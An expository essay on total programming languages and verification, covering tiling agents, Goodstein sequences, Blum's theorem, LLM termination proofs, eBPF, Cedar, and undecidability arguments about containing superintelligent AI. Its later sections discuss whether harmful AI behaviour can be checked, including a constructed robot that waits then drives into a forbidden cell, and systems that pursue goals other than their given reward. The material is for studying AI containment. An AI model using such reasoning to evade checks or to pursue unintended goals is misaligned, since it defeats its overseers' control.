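Axioms that only assert consistency, like the one PrudentBot uses, give a weaker kind of trust. They justify trusting T₀'s proofs that a program never does something, such as entering a locked room. If the program did enter the room, T₀ could prove it by following the program's steps, which would make T₀ inconsistent. But T₀ may be unable to refute a false claim that a program halts, because no finite run shows that a program runs forever. The chain doesn't have to stop for this weaker kind of trust. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein described an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent.

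Complete trust in successors can also backfire. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. It reasons that its successor will get the button pressed, so it leaves the job to that successor, which reasons the same way. Every agent responds promptly, but none ever presses the button. A deadline that every successor inherits would prevent this, because the number of steps left would then be a decreasing measure.

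Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from proof-based agents to logical inductors and related predictors. This partly overcame the obstacle to self-trust, but it lost the kind of cooperation that FairBot gets from Löb's theorem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The post considers a replacement called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it predicts for its opponent. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, so a company facing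 it could earn more by submitting a different bot.

Developers can also keep the proof checker where the agent can't change it. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that each change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can still prove things about the whole system. For the delivery robot, the runtime could hold the checker, just as it holds the endless loop. The robot could then receive any number of new controllers, all verified in the same theory T, without the guarantee weakening each time. The developers would have to trust T themselves, as Lean's users already trust Lean. The robot still couldn't approve every change to its own checker, because T can't show that a checker for T, or for anything stronger, is trustworthy.

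## Which functions are out of reach, and what do the others cost to write?

A total language can't express an evaluator for its own programs, and it also can't express some functions that have nothing to do with programs or proofs. The best-known example for System T, Gödel's small total language, comes from sequences of numbers that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944.

To build a Goodstein sequence, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in powers of 2 as well. We then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4, and subtract 1 again. We continue like this, raising the base by one each time, until the sequence reaches 0. Starting from 4, the first six terms are:

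| Base | Term written in that base | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² | 4 |
| 3 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 2·5² + 2·5 | 60 |
| 6 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | 109 |

The sequence ends, although it looks as if it will grow forever. From base 3 onwards, its coefficients are (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 5), (2, 1, 4) and so on. They decrease lexicographically, as in Ackermann's function, so the sequence must reach 0.

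From 4 to 0, the sequence has 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 2 terms, a number with about 121 million digits. Whenever the middle coefficient drops by one, the last coefficient jumps to just below the current base, and the base roughly doubles while that coefficient counts down again. The squared term disappears at base 402,653,184, and the base must then double about 400 million more times before the sequence reaches 0.

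With larger starting numbers, such as 16, the exponents contain powers too, and the proof needs a more complicated ordering. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence from any particular number ends, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that it can't prove this for all starting numbers at once. The lengths of the sequences eventually outgrow every function that System T can express, so System T has no program that takes a starting number and returns the length. A short Python program can compute the length, given enough time and memory.

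### Stronger theories

A language based on a stronger theory can express more functions. Turner notes that the limit depends on the typing rules for polymorphic functions, which work on values of any type. If those rules are permissive enough, a total language can express every function that is provably total in second-order arithmetic, a much stronger theory that also reasons about sets of numbers. That every Goodstein sequence ends can be proved in second-order arithmetic and also in Lean, so a programmer can write a Lean function that computes the length of any Goodstein sequence. But Lean still lacks an evaluator for all of its own total functions, and any extension that added one would lack an evaluator for the extended language.

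An agent is unlikely to need a function that System T cannot express. If a program always finishes within t(n) steps on inputs of length n, and System T can express t, then System T can also express the function the program computes, by simulating the program for t(n) steps. The limit t can be enormous, such as 2ⁿ or Ackermann's A(n, n). Any program for a function outside System T must therefore exceed each such limit on infinitely many inputs, and no agent could wait for those answers.

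The loss could still matter if a function were slow on a few inputs but fast on the ones the agent encounters. An evaluator for System T is one such function, because most programs people write finish quickly. Adding fuel, a limit on the number of steps the evaluator can take, recovers these cases.

Turner likewise concluded that the restriction doesn't seem to remove any functions we need, but he left open whether it removes any needed algorithms. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so a language could express every useful function and still force programmers to write slow versions of some.

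### Rewriting familiar algorithms

Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write use structural recursion, the only kind of recursion his language allowed. He based this on his experience with examples, not on a count. He found that many of the others could be rewritten in this form, and run just as fast, if the programmer added an intermediate data structure.

One of Turner's examples is fast exponentiation. We could compute x¹³ by multiplying by x 13 times, but it is quicker to square x repeatedly while halving the exponent and rounding down, so the exponent goes 13, 6, 3, 1, 0. A structural checker rejects this because it only lets a number fall by one per call. Turner's version first turns 13 into a list of its binary digits, lowest first (1, 0, 1, 1). It then recurses on the list, dropping one digit per call, and takes the same four rounds.

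Quicksort needs a bigger change. It takes the first element of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each group in the same way. For the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 6, the groups are 2, 1 and 8, 6. A structural checker rejects the recursive calls because neither group is literally a part of the original list.

Treesort instead puts the elements into a tree one at a time. The 5 goes at the root, smaller elements go to its left and larger ones to its right, and the same rule applies at every branch. The program then reads the tree from left to right. Building the tree uses structural recursion on the list, and reading it uses structural recursion on the tree. Treesort makes the same comparisons as quicksort. In this example, both compare 5 with the four other numbers, 2 with 1, and 8 with 6.

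Turner conjectured that, with practice, programmers would always find such a rewriting. His hardest case was an endless program, the sieve of Eratosthenes, which generates the primes by crossing out multiples. He had to build in a bound on the gap between consecutive primes to make the program obey his rule for codata.

Programmers today have to rewrite less. Lean accepts quicksort in its usual form if the programmer uses list length as the measure and proves that both sublists are shorter than the list they came from.

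### Blum's size theorem

Some functions have only very long programs in a total language. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this is true of every total language. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ, the language can express some function whose shortest program in it has more than f(n) characters, where n is the length of that function's shortest program in an unrestricted language such as Python.

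The proof reuses the diagonal argument against self-interpreters. We list the total language's programs from numbers to numbers in order of length, choose a limit k, and define

```
h(x)  =  (result of program number x on input x) + 1    if that program has at most k characters
         0                                              otherwise
```

1. No program in the total language with k characters or fewer computes h, because program number x gives a different result from h on the input x.
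2. The total language can still express h. Only finitely many programs have at most k characters, so h is 0 from some point on, and a program can store all the earlier values in a table.
3. A Python program for h needs an evaluator for the total language and the number k. It can be short even if k is enormous, because it can calculate k as f(m) from a much smaller number m.
4. The evaluator and the code for f have a fixed length, and m takes up only as many characters as it has digits. So if we choose a large enough m, the whole Python program has at most m characters.
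5. The shortest program for h in the total language has more than k = f(m) characters. Since we can assume that f never decreases, this is more than f of the Python program's length.

Suppose the blow-up is 2ⁿ and the fixed part of the Python program has 100,000 characters. Setting m to 100,100 adds six digits, for a total of 100,006 characters. In the total language, the shortest program for the same function has more than 2¹⁰⁰¹⁰⁰ characters, a number with about 30,000 digits.

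Nobody has a use for this h. It also has a short program in any stronger total language that contains an evaluator for the original language, although the stronger language has its own functions that need very long programs. The theorem guarantees that such functions exist, but it doesn't establish whether a programmer would want any of them.

### Where the termination proof goes

The programming-language researcher Robert Harper thinks the theorem points to a practical problem. In his blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (20 March 2014), he explains that the blow-up occurs because the reason a program terminates "must be baked into the code itself" in a total language, whereas in a partial language the programmer can prove termination separately or not at all.

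Harper's everyday example is the greatest common divisor, computed by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger:

(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (12, 6) → (6, 6) → (0, 6)

The answer is 6. The sum of the two numbers falls at every step, which proves that the program terminates. In a language with unrestricted recursion, the definition takes a few lines and doesn't have to include that proof.

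In System T, the programmer has to build in a timer, like the counter in Turner's sledge-hammer approach. A timer set to the sum of the inputs would start at 66 here, though the algorithm needs only five subtractions. Harper accepts that libraries could hide this from the programmer, but argues that the programs would still run more slowly than they should.

Harper also considers a more generous total language, such as one that stores numbers in binary and allows recursive calls on half of a number. This would help with some programs, but any fixed list of accepted termination arguments leaves others out. Harper expects that if anyone ever proves that the Collatz function terminates, the proof will be complicated, and that a language like System T would force the programmer to build that proof into a very simple program.

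A total language can require a termination proof without running it. When a recursive definition relies on a measure to show that it terminates, Lean checks the proof that the measure decreases at each recursive call, then compiles the definition as written. The compiled program for the greatest common divisor contains no timer or proof, so it does the same work as a version written without the termination requirement. Rocq can also remove proofs when it translates a program into OCaml.

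Harper agrees that this works. NuPRL, a proof assistant that Harper helped develop, starts from a partial language and keeps the termination proof "off to the side", so it can't slow the program down. Harper's complaint about speed therefore applies to System T and languages with a purely structural rule, but not to the way programmers usually write such functions in Lean or Rocq.

Blum's theorem still applies to Lean, because a Lean source file includes the proofs. If we construct h for Lean's total functions, a programmer can give Lean the short definition of h, but must then supply an astronomically long proof that it terminates, so the extra length is in the proof rather than in the code that runs.

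### How much of the proof can AI write?

Language models have become good at judging whether programs halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition, asking whether each program halts on every input. Under the competition's scoring, a correct verdict of "terminates" earns two points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero.

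Each model answered ten times for each program, and its verdict counted only if all ten answers agreed. Under this rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind PROTON, a specialised tool. GPT-5's answers disagreed on 3% of the programs. All the models did worse on longer programs, and most of GPT-5's mistakes were on programs with several threads.

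The models were much worse at supporting their verdicts. A model that classified a program as able to run forever also had to describe an endlessly repeating path through it, which an automatic tool checked. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind came with a valid path. Sultan and colleagues found that the models did better when they only had to state which inputs cause the endless loop. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time on its first attempt.

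A verdict of "terminates" needed no supporting evidence, so these scores don't measure the ability to prove termination, which a total language requires. Lean's checker won't accept agreement among ten answers as proof that a function terminates. The verdict could still help a developer decide whether to look for a proof.

Both of those models date from 2025. Newer models also write the proofs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for its planning programs in Lean.

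*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models especially well because their mistakes do no harm. If a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker, though the bug in Lean's kernel seven months later was an exception.

The largest demonstration so far concerns ordinary compiled software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

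The developers of these libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that check whether a library crashes on large numbers of generated inputs. The project turned the tests into mathematical statements about every input under 64 megabytes, and Rocq's kernel checked Claude's proofs of them. According to EconoTimes, the statements are that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

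If "exits normally" applies to every input, the proofs also establish termination, since a program stuck in a loop never exits. But verifiers often state a weaker property, that a program never does anything wrong while it runs, and an endless loop can satisfy that. So the "no crashes" result doesn't show whether Claude wrote 239 termination proofs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq code. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions takes roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs don't run when somebody uses the library, so the only added work is writing and checking them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

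For properties like these, somebody still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Termination needs less of this work than most properties because its specification is always the same. Every function must return a result for every input of its type. A total language imposes this requirement automatically, so the developer of a total agent can give a rejected function to an AI model and ask for a measure and a proof without first writing a specification.

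## What does totality buy for verification?

Verifying a program means proving that it behaves as intended on every input, instead of testing it on some. These proofs are simpler in a total language because they don't have to cover expressions that never produce a value.

### Ordinary algebra

In an ordinary language, replacing e − e with 0 can change what a program does, because e might run forever. In a total language, the replacement is always safe. It is also safe to replace "if the door is open then Wait, otherwise Wait" with "Wait", a change that would be wrong in Python if checking the door might hang.

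Programs that loop forever also complicate proof by induction. To prove something about every natural number, we prove it for 0 and show that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. Turner points out that this doesn't cover an expression that has the type of a number but loops. For instance, induction proves that every natural number is even or odd, but an expression that loops is neither. Proofs about programs in ordinary languages need an extra case for such expressions.

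Totality also means the order of evaluation can't change a result. Let first(x, y) return x and ignore y. Python evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, so it hangs on first(3, y) if y loops forever. Haskell evaluates an argument only when it needs the value, so it returns 3. If y finishes, both return 3, though Python may take much longer.

Turner's example is the operation "and" on truth values. If either side may loop forever, "and" has four distinct versions. One always evaluates both sides, one skips the right side when the left is false, one skips the left side when the right is false, and one runs both at once and answers as soon as either is false. In a total language all four give the same answers, so the compiler can use whichever is fastest.

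Haskell programmers can use the same algebra on the parts of a program that terminate, but they have to work out which parts those are themselves.

### Keeping the logic consistent

In a proof language, a loop could prove any proposition, as we saw at the start. The danger is just as easy to see with ordinary numbers. Take the definition

f(n) = f(n) + 1

A program defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 runs forever. If we treat the definition as an equation about numbers, subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. Anything follows from 0 = 1, including that a robot never enters a locked room, so a verifier that accepted this equation could "prove" any robot safe.

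Lean can still run such a function if the programmer marks it `partial`. According to Lean's manual, the kernel then treats the function as an opaque constant, so a proof may mention it but can't use its defining equation. Lean also requires the function's return type to have at least one value, so no one can use a partial function as a proof of 1 = 0. Only the definitions that proofs rely on must therefore be total, and other parts of the agent may run forever.

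Checking termination isn't enough to keep a logic consistent. The kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof of July 2026 was in the handling of certain nested data types and had nothing to do with termination. According to Lean's release note, an independent checker called nanoda didn't share the bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

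### Partial and total correctness

A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes, and totally correct if it also always finishes. A route planner that loops forever is partially correct, as it would be for any other task, because it never returns a wrong result.

In a total language, a proof of partial correctness is automatically a proof of total correctness. If a developer proves that every route the planner returns is a shortest one, the planner is certain to return one. Proving termination still takes work, but the developer can't forget to do it because the checker has to accept the program first.

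### Safety and liveness

Besides correct return values, developers usually want an agent never to do certain things and to do others eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction between these two kinds of requirement its standard form. The paper treats an execution as an endless sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If an execution violates it, the violation occurs within some finite beginning of the execution, and no continuation can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite beginning of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

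| Property of the robot | Kind |
|---|---|
| It never enters cell (5, 5) | safety |
| Any route the planner returns is a shortest one | safety |
| The planner finishes | liveness |
| It eventually obeys every stop command | liveness |
| It obeys every stop command within 0.2 seconds | safety |

Total correctness combines partial correctness, which is a safety property, with termination, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is equivalent to the conjunction of a safety property S and a liveness property L. An execution satisfies S if no finite prefix of it rules out P, and it satisfies L if it either satisfies P or has a finite prefix that rules out P.

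A liveness proof usually needs a measure that decreases, while a safety proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the robot starts at the depot, (0, 0), and delivers to (7, 3), and we want to prove that it never enters (5, 5). The invariant is that its row is at most 3. The robot moves north only when it is south of its goal, and its goal is always in row 0 or row 3, so no move can take it past row 3. This assumes that a failed move leaves the robot where it was.

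This proof doesn't depend on termination. If the robot's program hangs before answering, it issues no move, so it can't issue a forbidden one. And a total agent can still drive into the forbidden cell. Totality therefore does less to ensure that an agent never does harm than the word "guarantee" might suggest.

Sometimes a program is dangerous because it hangs. If a robot's motors keep running until the next command, the robot will hit a wall when its program hangs. To prove that it won't, we must show that the next command arrives before the robot reaches the wall. A termination proof shows only that the program eventually finishes.

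Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, points out that we can always find where an execution violates a safety property, but may need the whole infinite execution to see that a liveness property fails. A monitor can raise an alarm when the robot enters (5, 5), but it can't establish just by watching that a planner will never finish. A termination proof therefore provides something that observation can't. *Safety and liveness properties* explains that a program violates a deadline at a definite moment, when the clock passes the limit and there is still no answer. An ordinary timer can therefore detect a missed deadline.

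### Finishing and finishing in time

A program can provably terminate and still take too long to be useful, as Ackermann's function shows. A(4, 2) is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, a number with 19,729 digits. The usual recursive definition needs more than 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶ calls to compute it. At a billion billion calls per second, that would take more than 10³⁹⁴³⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A termination checker accepts this definition as well as a program that uses the formula 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 and finishes in a moment.

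*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) studies a language in which every loop fixes its number of rounds before it starts. Every program halts, but running times can grow extremely fast when loops are nested. Doubling a number x takes one loop, computing 2ˣ takes two nested loops, and computing a tower of x twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) takes three. A tower of five twos is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which equals A(4, 2) + 3. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time needed seven levels of nesting "might just as well contain an infinite loop", since on any input above 2 it would outlast the Milky Way.

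They also proved that when these programs have three or more levels of nesting, no algorithm can always decide whether their running time belongs at a lower level. So even in a language where termination is obvious, tight time limits can be impossible to find automatically.

### What does bound the time

Some termination proofs, such as the one for Euclid's algorithm, contain a usable limit on the number of steps. The proof for Ackermann's function doesn't.

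Synchronous languages such as Lustre avoid the problem by restricting what a program can do in one step. At each step, a Lustre program reads its inputs, computes its outputs from them and a fixed number of remembered values, and waits for the next step. It has no recursion and no loops whose length depends on the data, so the compiler can produce code for each step that runs a bounded number of instructions in a fixed amount of memory. The delivery robot would fit these restrictions, since it remembers two cells and makes at most four comparisons.

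The number of instructions a program runs doesn't determine how long it takes, because the same instruction can take far longer if its data must come from main memory. Worst-case execution time analysis accounts for this by combining the compiled program with a model of the processor. The analysis tool finds an upper limit on the time for each stretch of code and adds up the limits along the slowest path. It also needs a limit on the number of iterations of every loop. If the robot's breadth-first search expands at most 100 cells and each expansion takes at most 2,000 processor cycles, the search takes at most 200,000 cycles, or 2 milliseconds on a 100-megahertz processor.

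Researchers have also designed type systems that bound a program's resource use. The type of an input list might assign three credits to each element, and each step of the program uses one. If the type checker can confirm that the credits never run out, the program takes at most 3n steps on a list of n elements. Such a checker rejects the recursive Ackermann function, along with some fast programs whose resource use it can't bound.

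### A stop command

The robot reads its observations only between steps, so a stop command has to wait for the current step to end. We can add Stop to the possible observations, with a new case above the other five:

```
robot goal later Stop  =  (Wait, idle)
```

After reading Stop, the robot becomes the idle agent and never moves again. This is a safety property with an easy invariant, and we could also prove it in a language with loops.

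Totality adds a guarantee that the robot will eventually read the Stop command, provided the runtime delivers it, because every step ends. But it sets no limit on how long that takes. If each step takes at most 50 milliseconds and the robot travels at one metre per second, it covers up to 5 centimetres before it reads the command. If ten older observations are ahead of Stop in the queue, it covers up to 55 centimetres. And if the current step is computing A(4, 2) by recursion, the robot will never read the command in practice, even though its program has passed the termination checker.

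The developers can therefore limit the time of each step, split long searches into ticks as "deliberate" does, and have the runtime put Stop at the front of the queue. They can also fit a separate timer that cuts power to the motors when an answer is late. The timer works just as well on a robot programmed in Python with no termination proof.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux has a termination check in its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programmers can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into a running kernel to filter network traffic or monitor other software. An endless loop there could freeze the machine, so before a program runs, a component called the verifier tries to show that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. If the verifier can't show both, it rejects the program.

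The verifier traces the program's possible paths. It explores at most one million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. According to Sahu's slides on eBPF termination, people concluded from such limits that a verified program always ends in an "insignificant" time.

But eBPF programs can also call helpers, ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't examine. One of these, bpf_loop, repeats a piece of code a set number of times, like the loops that Meyer and Ritchie studied. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) nested calls to it and ran a verified program for 800 seconds while it held a lock that other parts of the kernel may have to wait for. They calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. For example, four nested loops that each repeat a million times make 10²⁴ rounds, which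 take about 32 million years at a billion rounds per second. Such a program meets the guarantee of termination but still makes the machine unusable.

Jia and colleagues also found that developers had fixed 22 security-related bugs in the verifier and 18 in the helpers in 2021 and 2022. They proposed dropping the verifier, writing kernel extensions in Rust, and using a timer to stop any that run too long. Stopping a program this way is difficult because the kernel must recover whatever locks and memory the program was holding. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions* (2026), adds a termination mechanism to eBPF that bounds the running time.

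The verifier also rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes u bytes into an 800-byte space and then at most 800 − u bytes after them. The two writes always fit, but the verifier tracks only the range of each number. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the total might reach 1,600 and rejects the program.

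Recent systems let the programmer supply a proof, which the kernel checks. When Cai and colleagues formalised one of these proof checkers, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and it also has a proven time limit. Keel starts a counter at a value proportional to the length of its input and lowers the counter before each round of any loop that depends on the input. The counter is a form of fuel, with a budget small enough to serve as a deadline. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the tool that prints Keel's C code, and the part of the eBPF verifier that works out what needs proving.

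### Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing policies, which are rules about who may do what. An application sends each request to Cedar, which allows it if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that checks each tool request from an AI agent against such policies before it goes through.

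Cedar has no general loops. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that most of its operations take constant time and the rest take time proportional to the size of their input, so it is guaranteed to answer, and to answer quickly. The restrictions also make it possible to check automatically whether two sets of policies always give the same decisions. In one example, a developer rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating task lists, and accidentally stops them from viewing their own lists too. The automatic check finds a request that the two versions decide differently. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

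Rice's theorem rules out such a tool for Python, and totality alone wouldn't make it possible. Even for System T, no tool can always decide whether two functions are equal. A tool that could would also solve the halting problem, by comparing a function that checks whether program p halts within n steps with one that always answers no. Cedar's designers had to leave out much more than endless loops. The tool itself also needs proofs, because *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) warns that small mistakes in translating policies into logic can silently make its answers wrong.

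*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one and that every function terminates. While working on the termination proof, they found that their validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them, could run forever. They thought this bug would have been hard to find by testing.

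Amazon deploys a different program, written in Rust. The developers run the Rust program and the Lean model on millions of random inputs and compare their outputs. This and related testing exposed 21 more bugs. The termination proof covers the Lean model, so the evidence that the Rust program terminates comes from tests in which it matched the model. The developers chose Rust because Lean has fewer programmers and libraries, and because bugs in the C code that Lean generates could be hard to trace. They didn't choose it for speed, since the Lean model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision in these tests and the Rust program took 10.

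None of this ensures that the policies themselves are right, which Cedar's documentation leaves to its users. When a policy causes an error during a decision, Cedar ignores that policy. So if someone misspells "owner" as "pwner" in a rule meant to forbid certain requests, the rule forbids nothing, and Cedar may allow those requests. The validator catches the misspelling, but only if the developers run it.

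## Does building AI systems that halt answer the undecidability arguments about AI safety?

Cedar's designers could check policies automatically because they left so much out of the language. Some researchers argue that nobody could check a very capable AI system this way, because no procedure can decide whether it will cause harm.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made this argument about AI that is smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Suppose we want a program called Harm, which takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people. We could then run R only when Harm answers no. They proved that Harm can't exist:

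1. Take any program T and any input I for it.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T halts on I.
4. So Harm answers yes about HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that its program must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. HaltHarm is a single fixed program, and only its input varies. So if an AI system runs any program it receives as input, knowing its source code wouldn't be enough to decide whether it will cause harm.

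*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the assumption. It points out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, developers need to verify only the system they are building, and they can design it not to run arbitrary programs. The response doesn't claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice, and it treats the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk.

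Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but dismissed them because they thought problems such as epidemics and poverty would require a Turing-complete language. They gave no proof of this, and System T can already express any function an agent is likely to need.

### The proposal to build machines that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also starts from an impossibility result. It assumes we have a judge, a program that decides whether an AI system's output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every system whether the judge would accept all its outputs.

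They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce any number, but a final step that clips the number to between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability. Averaging the outputs of two such networks also gives a number between 0 and 1, but adding them might not.

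Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. A step counter could force this, and so could a built-in parameter that eventually fixes the output. They also suggest subtracting a growing time cost from the system's reward. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it causes a flood. If the time cost eventually exceeded any possible reward, the broom would do better to stop.

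The counter guarantees halting, but the time penalty works only if the system pursues the reward it was given. Melo and colleagues worry about systems that pursue something else.

They claim that making halting decidable "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", especially alignment. They add that a decidable property may still take too much computation to check, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

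### When running the program is enough

The claim is correct for a system with finitely many inputs and a known limit on its running time. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network that takes inputs of L bits. We can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to every output. But even a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white picture has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, too many to test.

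They suggest designing for a limit of around 2⁸⁰ instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a one-megabit memory. Checking 2⁸⁰ cases would take about 38 million years at a billion cases per second, or two weeks at 10¹⁸ cases per second.

A system doesn't have to halt for this method to work. The delivery robot runs forever, but it has only two internal states, one for each order of its destinations, and the grid has 100 cells. Whether the robot could ever enter cell (5, 5) is decidable because the number of combinations of state and cell is finite, and a program can check all 200.

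### Halting programs with unlimited inputs

If inputs can be of any size, halting no longer makes the question decidable. We can show this with the function that ruled out a general equality test for System T, where p can be any program:

```
check n  =  1    if p halts within n steps
            0    otherwise
```

For any program p, there is a function that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and outputs 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This function is total, meaning it halts on every input, and it outputs 1 on some input exactly when p halts. A tool that could decide whether an arbitrary total program ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool exists. If 1 stands for a harmful action, no tool can decide whether an arbitrary total program is safe.

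Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves this for primitive recursive functions, a smaller class than System T's. He also explains that the programs don't need loops. Yuri Matiyasevich completed work on polynomial equations that lets us turn the search for an n where check(n) = 1 into a search for natural numbers that make a certain polynomial equal zero. A program can evaluate the polynomial with a fixed number of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then output 1 if the result is zero. No procedure can decide for every such program whether any input makes it output 1.

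We can turn the same construction into a robot. At each observation, it runs p for one more step. Until p halts, the robot returns Wait, and then it drives to the forbidden cell. Each reply takes very little time, and the definition passes the guardedness rule. But deciding whether this robot ever does harm means deciding whether p halts. The robot's endless loop runs p just as HaltHarm runs T on I, so requiring each step to terminate doesn't escape the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. The construction needs unlimited memory, though, because p may use more and more storage.

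| System | Can one procedure always decide whether it ever does harm? |
|---|---|
| Total program, one given input | yes, by running it |
| Total program, inputs of exactly L bits | yes, with up to 2ᴸ runs |
| Endless agent with finitely many states, in a known finite environment | yes, by checking every combination |
| Total program, inputs of any size | no |
| Endless agent with total steps and unlimited memory | no |

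Halting does make some questions easier. If two programs always halt but differ on some input, we can find such an input by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. With Python programs, one of them may never halt on that input, and we might never learn whether it would. Matos therefore places the equality of unrestricted programs one level higher in the standard ranking of undecidable problems than the equality of programs that always halt.

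Rice's theorem fails for total languages, since we can decide whether a total program returns 0 on input 5 by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable for any total language whose programs can be listed. They are all built from the program's outputs on finitely many inputs and limits on how complicated its outputs may be.

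A complexity limit can be defined by numbering the programs and requiring that, for every n, some program numbered at most n + 1,000 gives the same first n outputs as the program being checked. Program 5,000 meets this requirement automatically once n reaches 4,000, because it then counts as its own match, so only smaller values of n need checking. A procedure can therefore decide some properties that concern infinitely many inputs, but not the property "never outputs 1".

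The same pattern appears in neural networks. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies networks that read a text and return a number, always in finite time. It proves that no procedure can decide, for every network in a certain class, whether some text makes the network output 1. The question becomes decidable if we limit the length of the text or the number of bits used for each number, as real hardware does. But even with a fixed number of bits, the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially.

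Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that verification takes even more computation for a simplified type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They showed that a fairly small transformer can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ when N is 10. The shortest text that triggers a particular output can therefore be far too long to find by testing.

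### Proving safety by construction

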